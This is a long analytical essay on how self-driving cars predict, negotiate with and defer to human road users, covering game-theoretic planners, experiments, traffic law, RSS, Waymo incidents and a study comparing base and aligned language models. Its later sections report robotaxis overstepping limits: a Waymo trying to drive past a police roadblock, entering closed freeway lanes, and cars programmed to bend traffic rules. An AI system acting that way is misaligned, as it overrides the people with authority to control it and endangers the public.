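They also tested GamePlan with three human drivers on a real road. An aggressive driver was going straight while another driver waited to merge from a driveway. With GamePlan, the conservative driver yielded to the aggressive one. Without it, the aggressive driver and a neutral one both stopped, and eight seconds passed before the aggressive driver moved. This shows that the method can be used on a road, but one encounter of each kind is little evidence of how often it helps.

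GamePlan derives a rule about who should go first from a description of how people drive. Chandra and Manocha prove that the rule maximises welfare, which they define as the sum of each driver's value for moving multiplied by the reward for their turn. But they set each driver's value equal to their aggressiveness score, so a speeding driver with no need to hurry has a stronger claim to the junction than a careful one taking a child to hospital. GamePlan avoids the bias towards the wealthy that they object to in money auctions, but it favours aggressive drivers instead.

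### Can a driver cheat by looking aggressive?

An auction is *incentive-compatible* if every bidder does best by bidding what the item is really worth to them. Chandra and Manocha prove that GamePlan has this property, which would mean that patient drivers gain nothing by driving aggressively. The proof relies on a payment. If the driver in position k clears the junction after t_k seconds, their utility is

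value × 1/t_k − payment

Each driver's payment depends on the bids of the drivers behind. With two drivers, the first to go pays the other's bid multiplied by (1/t₁ − 1/t₂), and the second pays nothing.

Suppose a hatchback driver values moving at 3 and an SUV driver values it at 5. The first to go takes 5 seconds and the second takes 10, for rewards of 0.2 and 0.1. If the hatchback driver bids honestly, they go second and get 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. If they drive aggressively enough to score 6, they go first and get 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, but the auction deducts 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. That leaves them with 0.1, less than the 0.3 they would get by bidding honestly.

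In an advertising auction, the search engine collects a payment. Nobody collects one at a junction, so Chandra and Manocha replace the payment with the risk of taking an early turn. But a driver who goes first while everyone else yields faces very little risk, and the better GamePlan prevents collisions, the smaller that risk gets. If the risk were zero, the hatchback driver would get 0.6 from bluffing, twice as much as from honesty.

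Chandra and Manocha consider the worry that their method would encourage careful drivers to become aggressive, and answer that the risk penalty would exceed the time saved. This follows only if the risk equals the payment in the formula. Speeding and weaving are dangerous and can lead to a fine, which would probably still deter some drivers. But the payment deters every bluff that isn't worthwhile because it is tied to the other driver's bid, and the danger and the fines have no particular connection to that bid.

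The proof also assumes that a driver's measured score equals their true value for moving, so the score can't be false. A patient driver who speeds for five seconds counts as having become impatient. Yet when Chandra and Manocha criticise money auctions, they allow that drivers may bid more or less than a turn is worth to them. If we allow the same mismatch here and remove the payment, drivers can gain by acting as if a turn is worth more to them than it is. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out bluffing by drivers who can choose how aggressive to look. The collision rates don't rule it out either, because the simulation fixed each driver's style in advance.

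A related planner shows that the incentive doesn't depend on the auction. Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, convert the CMetric score into an estimate of a driver's attitude to risk, θ. They then model each driver as minimising

(1/θ) × log E[exp(θ × cost)]

where E means the expected value. If a manoeuvre has an even chance of costing 0 or 2, its average cost is 1. A cautious driver with θ = 1 treats it as costing about 1.43, while a risk-seeking driver with θ = −1 treats it as costing about 0.57. The planner finds trajectories that are best responses to one another given these attitudes.

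When a cautious car met a risk-seeking one, this planner tended to make the cautious car yield and keep its distance. Estimating a driver's attitude to risk also has a safety benefit. When the planner instead assumed that an aggressive or conservative human driver was neutral about risk, its error in the minimum distance between the vehicles increased by 10 percent. But a driver who learns to appear risk-seeking (θ = −1) will still get to go first.

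### Punishing bullies on the bridge

Cooper and colleagues tested whether a car could instead teach people to respect its turn. They studied *right-of-way bullying*, in which someone forces a cautious vehicle to yield even though the vehicle has the right to go first. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk for an online game with a one-lane bridge. Each participant drove one car with the arrow keys, and software drove the other.

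Each round began with one car noticeably closer to the bridge, and that car had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and were closer in half of them. They earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

For the 18 people in the control group, the software used a cautious policy. The software's car waited if it was further from the bridge, and if it was closer, it started to cross but backed off if the human drove onto the bridge. Cooper and colleagues counted a round as bullying if the human forced the car off the bridge and finished first when the car had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out at 26 seconds.

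The software that faced the other 37 participants was just as cooperative until someone bullied it. In the next round, it carried out what Cooper and colleagues call a *Stackelberg punishment*. If A is the car and B is the human, the car chooses its policy π_A to

maximise V_A(π_A, M(π_A)), subject to V_B(π_A, M(π_A)) ≤ θ

V_A and V_B are the car's and the human's expected payoffs, and M(π_A) is the human's best response to the car's policy. The parameter θ caps the human's expected payoff and has nothing to do with attitudes to risk. The car maximises its own payoff while keeping the human's at or below θ. Without the cap, the solution is the Stackelberg equilibrium. The harshest punishment would be to block the bridge for ever, which would also be bad for the car.

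Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents. The punishing car honked throughout the round, took the bridge first regardless of who had the right of way, and blocked the human for about 18 seconds before finishing. In the simplified game they used to compute the policy, going first was worth about 12 cents to the human and going second about 10. Bullying therefore gained the human about 2 cents, but the punishment in the next round cost them at least 8. If the human behaved in that round, the car went back to cooperating.

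In the control group, 2 people never bullied the car and the other 16 all bullied it more than once. In the group whose car punished bullying, 6 people never bullied it, and of the 31 who did and were then punished, 14 never did it again. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the policy had no effect (p = 0.0016). Most of the other 17 stopped after a few rounds, while bullying in the control group continued for far longer.

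The people who bullied the car generally knew they were driving unfairly. Only 32 percent of the control group said they drove fairly themselves, while 91 percent said the car did. One of them said that because the car was submissive, "I just did whatever was in my own best interests". In the group that faced punishment, 73 percent said they drove fairly, and 85 percent said the car did. So people in both groups recognised the norm, but many followed it only when they could be punished for breaking it.

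The horn may have contributed to the effect. The researchers noticed that without it, people didn't understand why the car behaved as it did. Comments in the exit survey suggest that the punishment mattered more, but the experiment didn't test the two separately.

The punishment would be harder to use on real roads. It worked in the game because the bully met the same car again in the next round. A robotaxi usually meets a different driver at the next bridge, so blocking that driver would punish the wrong person. Deliberately obstructing traffic would probably also be illegal. A large fleet could still build a shared reputation if people came to expect the same response from every car in it, but the punishment would have to fall on the drivers whose behavior prompted it.

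### Playing Chicken with pedestrians

Instead of punishing people afterwards, a vehicle could sometimes refuse to yield. Chicken has two equilibria in which one side always yields, and a third in which both sides act at random. In the third, with the payoffs in the bridge table, each side pushes with a probability of 5/13. They then collide in about 15 percent of encounters, a crash rate no company could accept, and both wait in another 38 percent.

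*Sequential Chicken*, the model that Soni and Fox tested, reduces the danger by spreading the decision over many small steps. It divides each path into squares. On every turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian each choose to move slowly, by one square, or fast, by two. If the vehicle is y squares and the pedestrian x squares from the point where their paths cross, the value of the position at time t, v(y, x, t), is the value of a small game with these outcomes:

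| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle slow** | v(y−1, x−1, t+1) | v(y−1, x−2, t+1) |
| **Vehicle fast** | v(y−2, x−1, t+1) | v(y−2, x−2, t+1) |

One can find the best strategy at every distance by working backwards from the squares where a collision happens. The model measures everything in seconds, so how bad a crash is equals the delay a person would accept to avoid it. Each side yields with a probability that rises as they get closer. As soon as one side slows down and the other doesn't, the faster one goes through. Because both sides have many chances to yield, the risk of reaching the collision point can be very small, but it can't be zero, or the other side would have no reason to give way.

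Soni and Fox tried this with 27 people, who each crossed in front of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 metres per second, so the researchers slowed the pedestrians down by telling them to put one foot in every floor tile. A passenger could cut the vehicle's power by releasing a switch. The researchers also had to hide pedestrians from the vehicle's normal obstacle map, because standard safety software is designed to prevent the kind of contact the vehicle was threatening.

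Nobody was hit, but the passenger made three emergency stops. The people involved said they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the operator's protection. Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 involved a real conflict over who would go first. Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of these and the vehicle in 43 percent. The closer the two got, the more likely the pedestrian was to have yielded, and the model fitted this pattern well.

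In the best fit, pedestrians treated a crash as only as bad as a 3-second delay. People would accept a much longer delay to avoid a real collision, but this vehicle was extremely slow and had someone on board to stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that pedestrians may have been avoiding the discomfort of having the vehicle enter their personal space, as well as a crash. If so, a vehicle might be able to discourage people from stepping out without putting them in physical danger.

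The experiment had no comparison with a vehicle that always stops, so we can't tell how much the threat deterred pedestrians from pushing ahead. The two sides also acted on different payoffs. The vehicle acted as if a crash were as bad as losing 100 seconds, while the pedestrians behaved as if it were as bad as losing 3. A model fitted to these crossings would need to be tested again before anyone used it with a fast car on a real street.

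### Do people take advantage of self-driving cars on real roads?

Alhuraish and colleagues looked for signs of exploitation in Waymo's recordings. They found 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the self-driving car and 3,172 in front of other human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven vehicles. Gaps were under 10 metres in 68 percent of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, compared with 52 percent of those in front of human-driven vehicles.

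Drivers may accept shorter gaps in front of the Waymo because they know it will brake and take advantage of that, or because they find it easy to predict and correctly judge that a shorter gap is safe. Alhuraish and colleagues think both may be involved. But the shortest gaps, those under 5 metres, were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1 percent against 14.4 percent), which doesn't suggest that drivers were recklessly bullying it.

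Speed also complicates the comparison. In 91 percent of the cut-ins in front of the Waymo, the other driver was going at least as fast. A car that is pulling away can safely enter a smaller gap than one that is about to slow down. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the vehicle behind was moving at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour, the difference persisted, at 7.51 metres against 9.25. But this comparison didn't account for the difference in speed between the two vehicles.

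One recommendation is that self-driving cars leave at least 2 metres of extra room when there is traffic in the next lane. That would make individual cut-ins safer, but it would also give other drivers more space to cut in.

*Beyond behavioural change* used data from the ride-hailing company Lyft to examine why human drivers follow self-driving cars more closely than they follow human-driven ones. It found that several mechanisms contribute, and emphasized that self-driving cars drive steadily and uniformly. A driver needs less of a gap behind a steady car, whether or not they expect it to yield.

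Reactions also differ between people. According to *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), a higher share of self-driving cars may provoke some types of driver to make more aggressive decisions, but it had no significant effect on defensive drivers. Pedestrians may even be more careful. In a survey reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving*, people described behaving more cautiously in front of automated vehicles than in front of ordinary ones in all but one scenario. The exception may reflect a belief that automated vehicles follow traffic rules more strictly. Survey answers are weaker evidence than recordings of behaviour, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone will try to take advantage of a driverless car.

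People's behavior around these cars hasn't made them crash more than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymos with human drivers in the same areas and years. Per mile, the Waymos were in 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. Other vehicles rear-ended them 40 percent less often, although one would expect more of these crashes if people cut in too closely or followed too near. Crash rates don't measure the time a car loses by yielding, however, so a Waymo could be very safe even if people can easily make it give way.

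### Waymo's assertive turn

Early Waymos were so cautious that Katherine Bindley, a Wall Street Journal reporter, called them deferential in an NPR interview carried by WHRO (2025). In 2025 Waymo reprogrammed its cars to be what it calls "confidently assertive".

That June, the San Francisco news site SFist reported Waymo's reasons. David Margines, a director of product management at the company, said engineers wanted to get passengers to their destinations faster and spare them the frustration of riding in a car that follows every traffic law to the letter. He also said the company's data showed that the change had made the cars safer. "Being an assertive driver means that you’re more predictable," he said, because the car does what people expect other humans to do. For example, a Waymo might begin rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian has nearly finished crossing, as most human drivers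 do, even though this is technically against the rules.

This is an argument for following a descriptive norm. Other road users have learned to predict ordinary drivers, so a car that is more law-abiding than they expect may surprise them. A driver who expects a Waymo to start rolling might run into the back of one that waits. The argument is limited because common behaviour includes a lot of bad driving. WHRO's interview also covered complaints about abrupt lane changes, illegal U-turns and risky manoeuvres after the change.

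Assertive driving may also change what other people expect, rather than just match it. If Waymos push forward more often, others have less reason to assume they will yield, and may stop trying to go first. Waymo doesn't mention this effect in its stated reasons, but the bridge experiment suggests it could happen. The dataset that Alhuraish and colleagues used can't show whether it has, because Waymo first released it in 2021, years before the change.

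The crash figures compare Waymos with human drivers, not with earlier Waymos, so they don't show whether assertiveness was an improvement either. Waymos have also disrupted emergency services and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, according to a CNN investigation summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026).

Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California regulators banned Waymos from the state's freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents, including one in which a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall, done by software update, covering how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand. These faults have more to do with who has authority on the road than with aggressive driving, since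 a car at such a junction has to obey the person directing traffic.

### Three robotaxis on one street

Most prediction models learn from human drivers, but robotaxis increasingly meet one another. In October 2026, a video showed cars from Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla stuck on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. According to the fullest account, 凤凰网's Chinese report *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Waymo and a Zoox had met head-on, and a Tesla Cybercab got stuck with them. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab tried to reverse out of the way and repeatedly moved back and forth, but the street stayed blocked.

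Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, points out that the three companies trained their robotaxis to deal with erratic human drivers, and that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. People might use eye contact or a wave to settle who goes first. The three companies' cars have no shared way of negotiating, so each has to guess what the others will do from their movements.

A video can't show what the three programs predicted, but a deadlock like this can happen without a bad forecast. If two cautious cars each predict that the other will move, both will wait. If both detect that neither is moving, they may start at the same time, detect a possible collision and stop again. Even GamePlan would help only if all three cars used the same scores and followed the resulting order.

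Within weeks, a driving error caused another standoff. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and trapped a Cybercab between itself and a second Waymo. The standoff on the narrow street, though, might have ended if all three companies had programmed their cars to follow even an arbitrary convention, such as having the car with the most room behind it reverse.

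## What may a self-driving car assume that others will do under the rules of the road?

The three robotaxis in Austin had no convention for who should reverse. Traffic law provides one for most encounters on the road. It sets out what each driver must do, which gives everyone else something to rely on. A driver with a green light can cross a junction at 50 km/h without first making sure that every car on the side road will stop.

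### The principle of trust

Lawyers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland call this reliance the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust. German courts developed it case by case, while Austria wrote it into its road traffic code. The Austrian provision, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 3 StVO 1960*, requires everyone on the road to be constantly cautious and considerate of one another, but allows each road user to trust others to follow the traffic rules.

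Austria's Supreme Court (OGH, 1994) held that this principle limits a driver's duty of care. A driver who relies on others as the code allows isn't negligent just because one of them breaks a rule. The court linked this to "permitted risk", the idea that relying on strangers is always somewhat dangerous and the law accepts some of that danger so that people can drive at all.

At the one-lane bridge, the hatchback's driver may therefore assume that the SUV will stop at the give-way sign, without estimating how many SUVs do. The assumption comes from a model of what drivers ought to do, but the hatchback's driver uses it in place of a forecast.

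Under the Austrian code, this trust doesn't cover children, people with impaired sight who carry a white cane or wear a yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, or anyone whose conspicuous behaviour shows that they can't recognise the dangers of traffic or act accordingly. Around these people, drivers must slow down and be ready to brake so as not to endanger them at all.

Swiss law also requires special care whenever there are signs that someone is about to break the rules, such as an SUV that isn't slowing down when it should. In *BGE 104 IV 28*, the Swiss Federal Court considered a driver who met a group of pedestrians wandering onto the road, talking and paying no attention to the car, while a waiting bus left little room to swerve. The court held that the driver had to expect one of them to end up in front of the car at any moment. It added that a driver generally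 can't appeal to the principle of trust with children, even if nothing suggests that they will misbehave.

Austrian courts have ruled on how far the exception for children goes. The OGH (1974) held that drivers must always allow for preschool children on the road breaking the rules, especially unsupervised ones, because experience shows that they often run across at the last moment. Another OGH (1974) ruling limited the exception to circumstances that suggest children may use the road. The court later applied this to children throwing snowballs at the roadside.

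The exceptions make the law depend partly on prediction, since drivers may not trust others to obey the rules where obedience is less likely. German courts go further and don't let drivers rely on others to avoid very common violations. In the 1960s, some German jurists wanted to narrow or abolish the principle, and debated whether drivers had a legal duty to drive defensively.

English common law reaches a similar result through the general duty to take reasonable care. In *London Passenger Transport Board v Upson* (1949), a bus had hit a woman crossing against the lights. Lord Uthwatt said in the House of Lords that a driver need not anticipate "folly in all its forms", but can't ignore what drivers know from experience about the forms it usually takes. Many American courts use wording closer to the Austrian code and let drivers assume that others will obey the law until they have reason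 to think otherwise.

### Turning the duty of care into numbers

A judge can decide after a crash whether a driver's trust in other road users was reasonable, but self-driving software needs a rule beforehand that covers every speed and distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a mathematical version of the duty of care called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

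They wanted rules they could prove safe because testing alone would take too long. Showing statistically that a car's decisions cause no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. RSS formalises five rules:

1. Don't hit someone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
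4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

For the first rule, they calculate how much room a car needs if the one in front suddenly brakes hard. In the worst case they allow for, the rear car is speeding up when this happens, keeps speeding up until it responds, and then brakes. The minimum safe distance is

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

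or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes at b_f at most.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these values to regulators. For illustration, suppose the rear car takes half a second to respond, accelerating at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If both are travelling at 100 km/h, the rear car covers about 14 metres before it responds and 69 metres while braking. The front car needs 48 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 35 metres, or about 1.3 seconds at that speed.

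| Speed of both cars | Safe gap if the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Safe gap if it could stop instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 26 m |
| 100 km/h | 35 m | 83 m |
| 130 km/h | 52 m | 133 m |

Only the last term of the formula depends on the other driver behaving reasonably. The other terms describe the rear car, so its maker can measure and guarantee them. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it needs less road to stop, and the safe gap at 100 km/h rises to 45 metres, so a car following at 35 metres could hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should fix b_f, the front car's maximum braking, as one of the assumptions that drivers are allowed to make about one another. To choose it, regulators must forecast how hard people brake and decide how much of that range a following driver must allow for.

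If the front car stays within the limit and doesn't reverse, the rear car will never hit it. The proof works by induction. Two cars can't collide without first coming closer than the safe distance, and when they reach that distance, the rear car still has just enough room to brake. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this part of RSS with proof-checking software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes and junctions, and conclude that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules.

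### Right of way is given, not taken

Under RSS, a green light gives a car priority but doesn't entitle it to drive into someone. When another car has run the red light and is stuck in the junction, the car with the green light has to brake if it has enough room to do so.

On the bridge, this sets a precise point at which the hatchback should stop relying on the sign. Suppose the SUV approaches at 50 km/h. We allow its human driver one second to respond, during which the SUV might accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and assume it then brakes at 4 m/s². The driver may then need about 46 metres to stop before the line. While the SUV is further away than that, the hatchback can drive normally, even if the SUV hasn't started to slow down. Once the SUV comes within 46 metres, its driver has a second to respond. If the SUV holds its speed during that second, it should be braking by the time it is about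 33 metres from the line.

If the SUV isn't braking by then, the fifth rule applies. The hatchback assumes that the SUV will keep its current acceleration, and the hatchback has to brake or steer away if that would prevent a crash without causing another. So RSS lets a car assume at first that another driver will follow the rules, and switches to a simple forecast when that driver breaks them.

The SUV driver still gets to go first, as in right-of-way bullying. Under RSS, the SUV driver is responsible for any crash, but a driver who expects the hatchback to brake has little reason to worry about that.

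*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions. A car is obliged not to drive aggressively and permitted to drive assertively, and the line between them depends on what a society accepts. Someone used to driving in Rome might choose different values from someone used to driving in Zurich.

### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour

Other standards leave some of these choices open. *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), usually called IEEE 2846, is a standard from the IEEE, an engineering organisation. It defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers have to consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake, but doesn't set numerical values for the assumptions. A separate IEEE draft, P3321, gives guidance on choosing values for a particular scenario and updating them as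 it unfolds. The 2022 edition of IEEE 2846 is still current, although the IEEE (2026) has a draft amendment.

A white paper from the IEEE (2023) explains that human drivers form their assumptions about what others might foreseeably do from long daily experience. But experience can't settle which assumptions are reasonable. Suppose a car assumes that the driver ahead will brake no harder than 8 m/s², and recordings show that one driver in fifty brakes harder than that in an emergency. A developer could learn from the recordings how often the assumption fails, but deciding whether the car may still rely on it means weighing some people's safety against everyone's travel time. And if the assumed values were based on recordings, the behaviour a car had to allow for would change if drivers became more aggressive.

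UN Regulation 157 covers cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways. It took effect in 2021 with a top speed of 60 km/h. An amendment in force since 2023 raised this to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. Such a car must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and that a competent and careful human driver could prevent.

The regulation's model of this driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that a vehicle cutting in is a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at up to about 7.6 m/s². For cut-ins, the original text also gives a formula. The automated car has to avoid a collision if, when the other vehicle enters its lane, the time left before impact is more than

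v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

where v_rel is how much faster the automated car is going. If it is going 36 km/h faster, or 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, which is a gap of roughly 12 metres. The formula doesn't require the car to avoid a crash with someone who cuts in closer than that.

These reaction times are the descriptive part of the regulation, but the phrase "competent and careful" excludes the drunk, tired and distracted drivers in real traffic. The benchmark therefore describes how fast people can respond when they drive as they ought to. It also indirectly limits how badly the other driver can behave before the automated car no longer has to prevent the crash.

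### Blameless crashes

The main objection to designing cars this way is that a car can follow every rule and still crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, can't guarantee that none of them will hit it. They want the car to never *cause* a crash and to make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, though its passengers may still be injured in crashes that others cause.

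They reply that allowing for the worst case would stop traffic. A car that refused to be surrounded would have to stay parked. One that changed lanes only when no other driver had to adjust would hardly ever change lanes in a busy city. The table shows the same problem. A car that treats the one ahead as if it could stop instantly needs a gap of 83 metres at 100 km/h, and other drivers would keep moving into it. This is the freezing robot problem again, but caused by assumptions about what people *could* do rather than by uncertain predictions.

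The reply succeeds against anyone who demands absolute safety, but it doesn't show that a car should trust others as far as RSS permits. When the SUV is still 60 metres from the bridge and approaching at full speed, slowing slightly might delay the hatchback by a second. A good forecaster would probably slow down, as would a careful human driver. RSS doesn't yet require this, but it doesn't forbid it either, so RSS works better as a minimum than as a complete way to drive.

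Children are a harder problem. In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian stands at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car can drive at normal speed, and isn't responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop. An Austrian driver couldn't rely on an unaccompanied five-year-old to wait. The paper says the parameters need adjusting for pedestrians, but its priority rules depend on the road and the lights, not on the pedestrian's age. Software that followed the principle of trust would need to recognise children and predict where they are likely to be.

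This matters for cars already on the road. US safety agencies are investigating a Waymo that struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### When a person overrides the rules

A self-driving car can't always rely on the usual rules of the road, because some people have the authority to suspend them. Under Bundesversammlung's *Strassenverkehrsgesetz* (1958), the Swiss road traffic act, police can temporarily restrict or divert traffic, and drivers must follow their directions over signals and road markings. American officers have similar powers.

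On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. Officers were using a *traffic break*, in which patrol cars with their lights on slow or stop the vehicles behind them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a driverless Waymo reached the stopped cars and tried to get round them. It edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. Officers moved their cars to block it, one swerving into the gap, and the Waymo returned to the queue.

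The Waymo had room to pass until the officers closed the gap, but it did not have permission. Hogan recalls also being confused by a first traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind the patrol car. A model that treated the police cars as slow vehicles might correctly predict that there was space to overtake but miss that overtaking was not allowed. The officers eventually stopped the Waymo by blocking its path, which would have worked on any vehicle, whether or not it recognised their authority.

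The footage can't show why the software tried to pass. In an earlier recall over construction zones, Waymo did give regulators two possible causes. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, the cars could fail to recognise the zone or put too much priority on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second would be a mistake about what matters more, so better recognition alone wouldn't fix it.

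Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's two November recalls appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Waymos had entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, without any collisions or injuries. Waymo hadn't yet found a fix.

The recall over hand-directed junctions followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

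This car did recognise the officer's authority, so its mistake was different from the one on the freeway. A car should update its forecasts when the evidence changes, but an officer's instruction to stop still applies when a passing bus hides the officer. The car has to remember the instruction until it receives a new one or has clear evidence that the officer has stopped directing traffic.

A self-driving car also has to decide whose instructions to follow. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wants federal safety tests to cover such cases, and notes that NHTSA warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Under this proposal, manufacturers would have to show when a person with legitimate authority can override a car's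 normal behaviour, and what the car does when it isn't sure. A uniform would help the car decide, but the first person to direct traffic around a crash is often a bystander, and most human drivers would follow that person's signals.

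## Do language models predict what people do or what people should do?

Engineers can keep a self-driving car's predictions of how people drive separate from its rules for how they should drive by training the forecasting model on recorded traffic and writing the rules of the road into the planner. A language model, however, learns both how people behave and how they ought to behave from text, and it uses the same network to answer questions about either.

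Its training also has two stages with conflicting aims. Developers first train the network to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of human writing, which produces a *base model*. Given half a transcript of a bad-tempered negotiation, a base model continues it the way such transcripts tend to go, including the insults. Developers then turn it into an *aligned model*, the kind behind a chatbot, by training it on examples of good answers and usually on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Few raters would prefer an answer that recommends revenge, and a model that has learned not to recommend it may also have become worse at predicting when people will take it.

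### Base models against aligned models

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, looked for this effect in 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its aligned version. Both had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game:

- **Bargaining:** two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round, and get nothing if they never agree.
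- **Negotiation:** a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can leave to deal with someone else.
- **Persuasion:** over 20 rounds, a seller describes products to a buyer, who decides whether to buy each one. The seller profits from every sale, whether the product is good or bad.
- **Matrix games:** 195 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.

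Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the history up to a person's decision, then read off the probability of each possible next token instead of having the model write an answer. If "accept" had a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of accepting was 0.54/0.90, or 60 percent. The model whose predictions correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. They excluded a pair of models from the comparison for a game if either model put too little probability on valid decisions, or if both predicted badly.

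They also tried two datasets with no repeated interaction. One had 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, and the other had 1,001 choices between two lotteries.

| What the models predicted | Base model won | Aligned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

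Base models won 213 to 22 across the four repeated games, while aligned models won by 4.1 to 1 on one-shot games and 2.2 to 1 on lotteries. One-shot Chicken was one of the aligned models' narrowest wins, at 48 to 23.

The same reversal appears within the repeated games. In the first round, aligned models did better in bargaining (61 to 32), negotiation (39 to 33) and persuasion (30 to 23). From the second round on, base models did better in all three (82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8). So the base models' advantage seems to depend on the players having a history with each other.

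Input format does not explain the gap. Aligned models normally receive a chat format and base models receive plain text, but base models still won 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat format, which the base models had never been trained on. Rewording the request also made little difference. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 105 to 3 when the models were prompted to predict what a human would do, and 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish player.

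### Why alignment might have this effect

Shapira and colleagues think that people in one-shot games and lotteries behave roughly as theory recommends, while people in repeated games bluff, retaliate and respond to how the other side has treated them. If so, alignment would help models predict the first kind of behaviour and make them worse at predicting the second. They argue that if alignment simply damaged models, aligned models would have lost to unaligned ones in every setting.

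The mathematics of preference training suggests how this could happen. In its standard form, the ideal result of training gives each response x a probability proportional to

π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where π₀(x) is the base model's probability, r(x) is a reward that reflects what raters approve of, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the base. Suppose a base model gives a 60 percent chance that an insulted buyer will accept an offer and 40 percent that the buyer will refuse out of anger. If accepting has a reward 1 higher and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of accepting by e², or about 7.4. They rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the forecast becomes 92 percent. The buyer hasn't changed at all.

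This account fits the results, but the study doesn't test it directly in repeated games. The win counts show which model predicts people's decisions better, but not whether the aligned models err towards fairness. For one-shot games, the researchers did measure how strongly predictions correlated with Nash equilibrium. The correlation was 0.41 for the aligned models and 0.28 for the base models, compared with 0.62 for people's actual choices.

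But Nash equilibrium is a standard of rationality. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to defect, and a rater who values cooperation would be unlikely to approve of that. "Normative" therefore covers two standards in this study, and evidence that aligned models lean towards one isn't evidence that they lean towards the other.

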